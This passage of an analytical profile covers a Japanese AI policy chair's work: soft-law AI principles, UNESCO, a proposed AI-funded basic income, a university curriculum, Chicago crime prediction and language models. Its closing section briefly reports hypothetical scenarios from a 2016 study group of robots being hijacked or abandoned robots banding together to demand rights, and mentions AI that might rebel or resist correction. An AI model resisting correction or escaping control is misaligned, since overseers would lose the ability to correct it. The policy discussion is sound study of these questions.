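The United States had left UNESCO, and China was about to become its largest contributor. Sudoh told the October meeting that a UNESCO declaration would carry weight in developing countries and that Europe and Japan needed to respond to China's influence there. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi presented the council's seven principles at a UNESCO forum in Morocco that December, but condensed them into three. He said he preferred "human-oriented" to the council's "human-centered", because putting humans at the center had damaged the environment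 around them.

In 2020 Sudoh joined the expert group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which member states adopted in November 2021. The recommendation is non-binding, like the Japanese principles, but it says governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Japanese principles contain no list of forbidden uses.

### The argument over soft law

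Both councils chose soft law, meaning guidelines and principles that carry no legal penalty. Sudoh had to defend this choice in December 2018, when the newspaper *Nikkei* reported on its front page that the council would demand accountability from companies and that legislation would follow. After the report drew worried enquiries, Sudoh told members that neither the government nor the chairs had any such plan, and that the principles were "non-binding", like the OECD's. The member from the Medical Association asked whether breaking them could lead to punishment. Sudoh replied that they were ideals, and that he hoped others would write guidelines to reflect them.

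The usual argument for soft law is that AI changes faster than parliaments can legislate. For example, the council corrected the sixth principle's requirement for complete data by email. If that requirement had been in a statute, most Japanese companies using AI might have been breaking the law until parliament amended it. Sudoh also wanted to leave room for research while keeping AI under some social control, and he thought other countries would accept non-binding principles more readily.

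One objection to the principles is that nobody can enforce them. A job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects cannot sue under the sixth principle and has to rely on some other law. The companies that the principles are supposed to restrain also had a large part in writing them. Ohya pointed out that companies hold back mainly when rules are unclear, and he wanted the government to say plainly who is responsible for what and what is forbidden. The principles are too vague to do this, and they leave ordinary accident law in place, so a developer can follow all seven and still not know who will pay when a self-driving car hits someone.

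The reaction to the *Nikkei* article suggests that soft law has some force, since companies cared a great deal about the wording. But they were worried because they thought legislation was coming, and once Sudoh assured them it wasn't, they had less reason to pay attention.

Seeking agreement also meant leaving out a contested subject. In November Noriko Kondo, who led the older people's technology group, asked for a message about a peaceful society without war. Sudoh pointed out that China and France had openly adopted military uses of AI. Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan said that a restriction would restrain only Japan, and Kondo replied that this was how men think. Sudoh called her point important but left it out, because he considered it very risky to bring the G20 a subject on which it could not agree. His judgement about the G20 was reasonable, but the principles were also meant for Japan,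 which did not need the G20's consent to address its own use of AI.

### What the 2024 guidelines and the 2025 Act kept

In April 2024 MIC and the economy ministry published the AI Guidelines for Business, which replaced MIC's separate guidelines for developers and users, along with the economy ministry's guidance on AI governance. The new guidelines keep the Social Principles' three values of dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability, and list ten principles. Nine are the seven Social Principles, with fairness, accountability and transparency now counted separately. The tenth is safety, which the MIC Conference had included from the start. Fukuoka had asked in November 2018 why the Cabinet Office draft covered security but not safety, and Sudoh had agreed that it should mention both.

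The new guidelines are still voluntary, but they are more practical than the Social Principles because they set out separately what developers, providers and business users should do.

The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, keeps the councils' approach but does not restate the seven principles. It requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms and creates a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister. The government may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and may advise companies, which are supposed to cooperate but face no fines under the Act if they don't. The European Union, which was drafting its ethics guidelines at the same time as Sudoh's council, passed a binding AI Act with large fines in 2024.

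Sudoh was still chairing the MIC Conference on 7 March 2025, more than eight years after it began. By then much of the government's advice on AI came from a newer body, the AI Strategy Council, which started in 2023 under Yutaka Matsuo, a former member of the Human-Centric AI Council.

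## His public positions on jobs, income, education and generative AI

Sudoh explained his views most fully in his keynote on 16 December 2018, at an international conference on human beings in an age of AI. He summarised the draft principles that the Human-Centric AI Council published eleven days later, but the proposals about income and university teaching were his own.

### Jobs

Most of the keynote's job forecasts came from other people. Sudoh played part of a TED talk by Kai-Fu Lee, who expected repetitive jobs to disappear within five years and routine work within ten. Lee's examples were shop assistants, lorry drivers, radiographers and the hospital staff who take blood. He thought this was fortunate because people could then spend their time on work that needs compassion. His chart put scientists and analysts low on compassion, and Sudoh joked that they might indeed be cold compared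 with managers.

Sudoh said that routine work in scientific laboratories no longer needed people. He cited two researchers he had heard at an OECD conference in October 2017: Stephen Roberts of Oxford, who had announced the end of the era of human science, and Ross King of Manchester, who had only robots and AI working in his laboratory. But King concluded that people and robots together do better science than either can alone, so his example is weak support for a laboratory without people.

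Lee's first deadline passed in 2023, when Japan still had shop assistants and was short of lorry drivers. His second is 2028.

By then Sudoh's own emphasis was shifting from the shortage of jobs he had worried about in 2018 to a shortage of workers. In February 2024 he gave a webinar for the Tokyo Foundation, with slides titled *DXを高度化する生成・マルチモーダルAIと人間の社会的行為*. He still thought AI could greatly reduce the purposive side of work, the efficient pursuit of a given goal. But he also showed an OECD forecast that by 2060 Japan would have 80 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64, and argued that the country would then be unable to manage without AI. Shortages of jobs and workers could occur at the same time if AI takes over office work and hospitals still can't find nurses.

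### A basic income paid for by AI

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Sudoh came to the subject through Christopher Pissarides, an economist at the London School of Economics who shared the 2010 Nobel prize. In the keynote, Sudoh said Pissarides thinks mass unemployment would ruin the present welfare system, because health and pension funds depend on contributions from people in work. Governments would then have to fund a basic income by taxing high earners, such as the car executive Carlos Ghosn. In his slides, which draw on a *Forbes* article of September 2017, Sudoh credits Pissarides with a broader plan that also taxes property and capital gains, including the profit on selling a house.

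Sudoh didn't think high earners alone could pay for a basic income. The Liberal Democratic Party, then in government, had invited him to speak at its headquarters with Hiroaki Kitano and Hiroshi Nakagawa from the council. He told the party that about 40% of the value added by AI should go into a fund for basic income, though his slide has only "some portion". He also said Japan would have to change its present system completely to introduce any basic income.

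Pissarides would tax people who have become rich, whatever the source of their money, while Sudoh would tax the source. Sudoh's approach has an advantage if AI's gains stay inside companies, where a tax on salaries would miss them. The fund would also grow as AI grew.

The payments would be small at first, though. If AI added 10 trillion yen of value in a year, for example, the fund would get 4 trillion. That is roughly 32,000 yen a year for each of Japan's 126 million residents, or less than 2,700 yen a month. The full basic state pension in 2018 was about 65,000 yen a month. To pay everyone that much at Sudoh's rate, AI would have to add about 245 trillion yen a year, more than 40% of Japan's whole economy at the time. Many people could lose their jobs long before AI added that much.

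Sudoh did not explain how to measure AI's share of value added. Value added is what a business earns from sales minus what it pays other businesses for goods and services, and it has to cover both wages and profits. If a hospital buys a program that reads scans and its doctors then treat more patients, the accounts won't show how much of the extra income came from the program. A hospital that had to pay the levy would have a strong incentive to attribute that income to its doctors. Nobody could have calculated the taxable amount at the time. In September 2018 the economist Tomohiro Inoue, who had served on Sudoh's 2016 study group, told a land ministry seminar that no statistics yet showed AI raising Japan's productivity or growth.

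Sudoh also did not settle who would pay the levy when a Japanese company rents its AI from an American one. He had noted in the same speech that the big American firms were steadily accumulating data. A levy on the Japanese customer would discourage companies he already thought too slow to adopt technology. He estimated that only about 10% of them used cloud computing.

The 40% was Sudoh's own figure. His study group had been more cautious in its June 2016 report, which he reproduced in his lecture to Tokyo students that December. The group recorded the view that Japan should consider a basic income, and added that the idea had both merits and drawbacks and needed study from several angles.

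The slides from 2024 and 2025 do not mention a basic income, but Inoue argues in *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* (2026), a presentation on MIC's website, that AI will make one necessary. Unlike Sudoh, he argues that demand may fail to keep up with what AI can produce and cause a deflationary slump. A basic income would give people without wages money to spend.

### Philosophy before algorithms

Describing the council's education principle, Sudoh said that people would have to evolve or they would be unable to cope with AI. His own proposal was a three-stage curriculum for the University of Tokyo.

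The first stage is philosophy and logic. In the keynote he argued that everyone sees things through ideas they already hold, so students should study how knowledge works and learn to look from several points of view. He said they should also study how people exist in the world. His example, in the spirit of Heidegger, was the sun, which warms people and makes plants grow before it is an object of physics. Logic then helps students connect one way of seeing with another.

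The second stage covers mathematics, data science and algorithms. According to the 2018 paper on co-evolution, this stage decides whether people can control AI as a tool. Students learn to state a problem as a mathematical model, then choose a suitable algorithm or combine several. The methods range from linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, to neural networks. Sudoh said anyone could learn the standard methods from free online courses, so he wanted the university to attempt harder ones. His own team was working on algorithms that use non-Euclidean geometry.

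In the third stage, students use powerful computers on real projects and learn by trial and error. Sudoh planned to involve companies and was especially interested in medical data. For example, a student might try to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. She would first ask whether a return means the same thing to the patient, the doctor and the insurer, then choose a method and test it on real records.

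Teaching philosophy before algorithms makes sense given that Sudoh had seen governments define "unemployment rate" differently. A student who goes straight to the algorithms could fit a model well to figures that don't measure the same thing. But Sudoh offered no results from students taught in this order, and some might see the point of philosophy only after a project had gone wrong.

Language models have since made the second stage harder to justify, at least as a condition for using AI. Sudoh observed in both the 2024 and the 2025 slides that people can now operate advanced AI in ordinary language instead of code, which he called the "democratisation" of AI. A student can get a working algorithm by asking for one, but she still needs the mathematics to tell whether it suits her problem, and that judgement is closer to what Sudoh meant by control. The 2025 slides have "training people"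 in their title but do not return to the curriculum. They show Google's experiments with AI that helps teachers plan lessons, and Sudoh adds that AI will greatly affect how universities teach and do research.

### Crime prediction in Chicago

In May 2018 Sudoh visited the Chicago police, who had started using a crime-prediction system called HunchLab the year before. He said in the keynote that AI analysed pictures from 30,000 cameras, and nearby microphones picked up sound. The system combined these with the season, the weather, the state of the economy and past crimes. A map then showed where a killing was likely in fifteen minutes' time, and a patrol car went there and waited. Many of the people carrying guns were teenagers, and the police hoped to deny them the chance to shoot.

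The police told Sudoh that killings had fallen by 44% compared with 2016. He named no independent evaluation and did not say which area or months the figure covered. It can't describe all of Chicago over a full year, because the city had more than 750 killings in 2016 and about 650 in 2017, a fall of around 15%. Because 2016 was exceptionally violent, killings would probably have dropped somewhat without any software. A fair test would compare districts that had the system with similar districts that didn't.

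Sudoh had described to his council a documentary that the broadcaster NHK made that summer. He acknowledged the human rights objections in it, but replied that the high-crime area he had visited was not a world of gentlemen and that the police had to go this far.

This answers only part of the objection. The map predicts where crime will happen, and a high murder rate may well justify more patrols in a particular street. But a dangerous street does not justify repeated visits to an innocent man, as in the documentary. Past crime data are also a doubtful guide, because police record more offences where they patrol more, and the system may send them back to the same streets. In October Sudoh had seen both sides, but in the keynote he mostly defended the police.

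He was just as relaxed about a plan in Nice, whose deputy mayor he had met in March. As he understood it, the city would use AI to analyse camera images for signs that tram passengers were irritated by the traffic, then spray a calming perfume into the carriage. Sudoh said that as he listened, he thought some people in Japan would criticise this, but he didn't say whether he would.

### Language models

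Much of Sudoh's recent material on generative AI consists of other people's charts, with short comments of his own. In the 2024 slides he warned that people could use it to spread cunning disinformation and draw large parts of society into harmful conformity. He wanted AI governance to include objective measures of AI's effects on areas such as consumer protection, health care and the environment, and to give everyone with an interest in the outcome a say.

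He outlined how a language model works. It splits text into small units called tokens, turns each into a list of numbers, marks its position, relates the tokens to one another, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. He was less careful with the results. One slide shows Google's Gemini beating human experts on 30 of 32 academic tests with a score of 90.0%. Google had claimed that Gemini beat earlier models on 30 of 32 tests, and that it beat human experts on one of them with a score of 90.0%.

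A year later, he was most interested in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. It began to stop and recheck its own steps, although nobody had programmed it to. In the 2025 slides, Sudoh called this "reflection" and contrasted R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he considered intuitive but weaker at logic. This kind of reflection is much narrower than the kind he wants from people. He was broadly right that GPT-5 would combine intuition and logic, though he thought it might not appear until 2026. OpenAI released it in August 2025, with a mechanism that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

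The same slides describe the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that turns a group's conflicting opinions into a statement they can all accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 439 people in Britain, who discussed public policy in small groups. One member of each group also wrote a statement, and 56% of participants preferred the machine's. Sudoh commented that AI can mediate but cannot yet be a chair, because a chair has to persuade people. He asked whether we should never let it become one, and urged universities to study the question without cynicism. A chair also has to answer for the result, as Sudoh did after the *Nikkei* report.

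He ended with three priorities for researchers, which he labelled as his own opinion. The first is to improve AI's understanding of language, since it is debatable how far a model understands the convincing text it produces. The second is to bring AI's moral reasoning into line with people's. Here he cited direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. This method can teach a model which answers people like, but may not teach it the moral reasons for those preferences. The third is to keep studying several scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

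### Superhuman AI and robots

Sudoh does not appear to have published his own view on whether people could lose control of AI. His 2016 lecture includes scenarios of this from the MIC study group's report. In one, an attacker takes over a robot's software, and the remedy is to disconnect and restart the robot. In another, "stray robots" abandoned by their owners band together and demand the vote. The group rated this unlikely but very damaging, and suggested limits on developing AI that might rebel.

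He came closest to the subject at a university conference in March 2025. Chuo University's *ELSI's Challenges in the Era of Advanced AI* (2025) reports that he presented DeepSeek-R1 as an example of AI that surpasses human abilities. He expected AI to transform fields including health care, finance, transport and national defence, and concluded that it was becoming more important to ask what a society that uses AI should be like. This is a reason to study the ethical and social issues, but he did not discuss what to do if such a system resisted correction.

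He then turned to AI that can take action. According to a Chuo University notice, his subject at a July 2025 seminar was trends in generative AI and its governance, including agents, which carry out tasks in several steps on their own. In his final lecture in February 2026, he also discussed "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines, and Chuo University's short account mentions the potential of AI robots. Robots would matter a great deal in the ageing Japan he described in his 2024 slides, because language models alone cannot do physical work such as lifting a patient out of bed.
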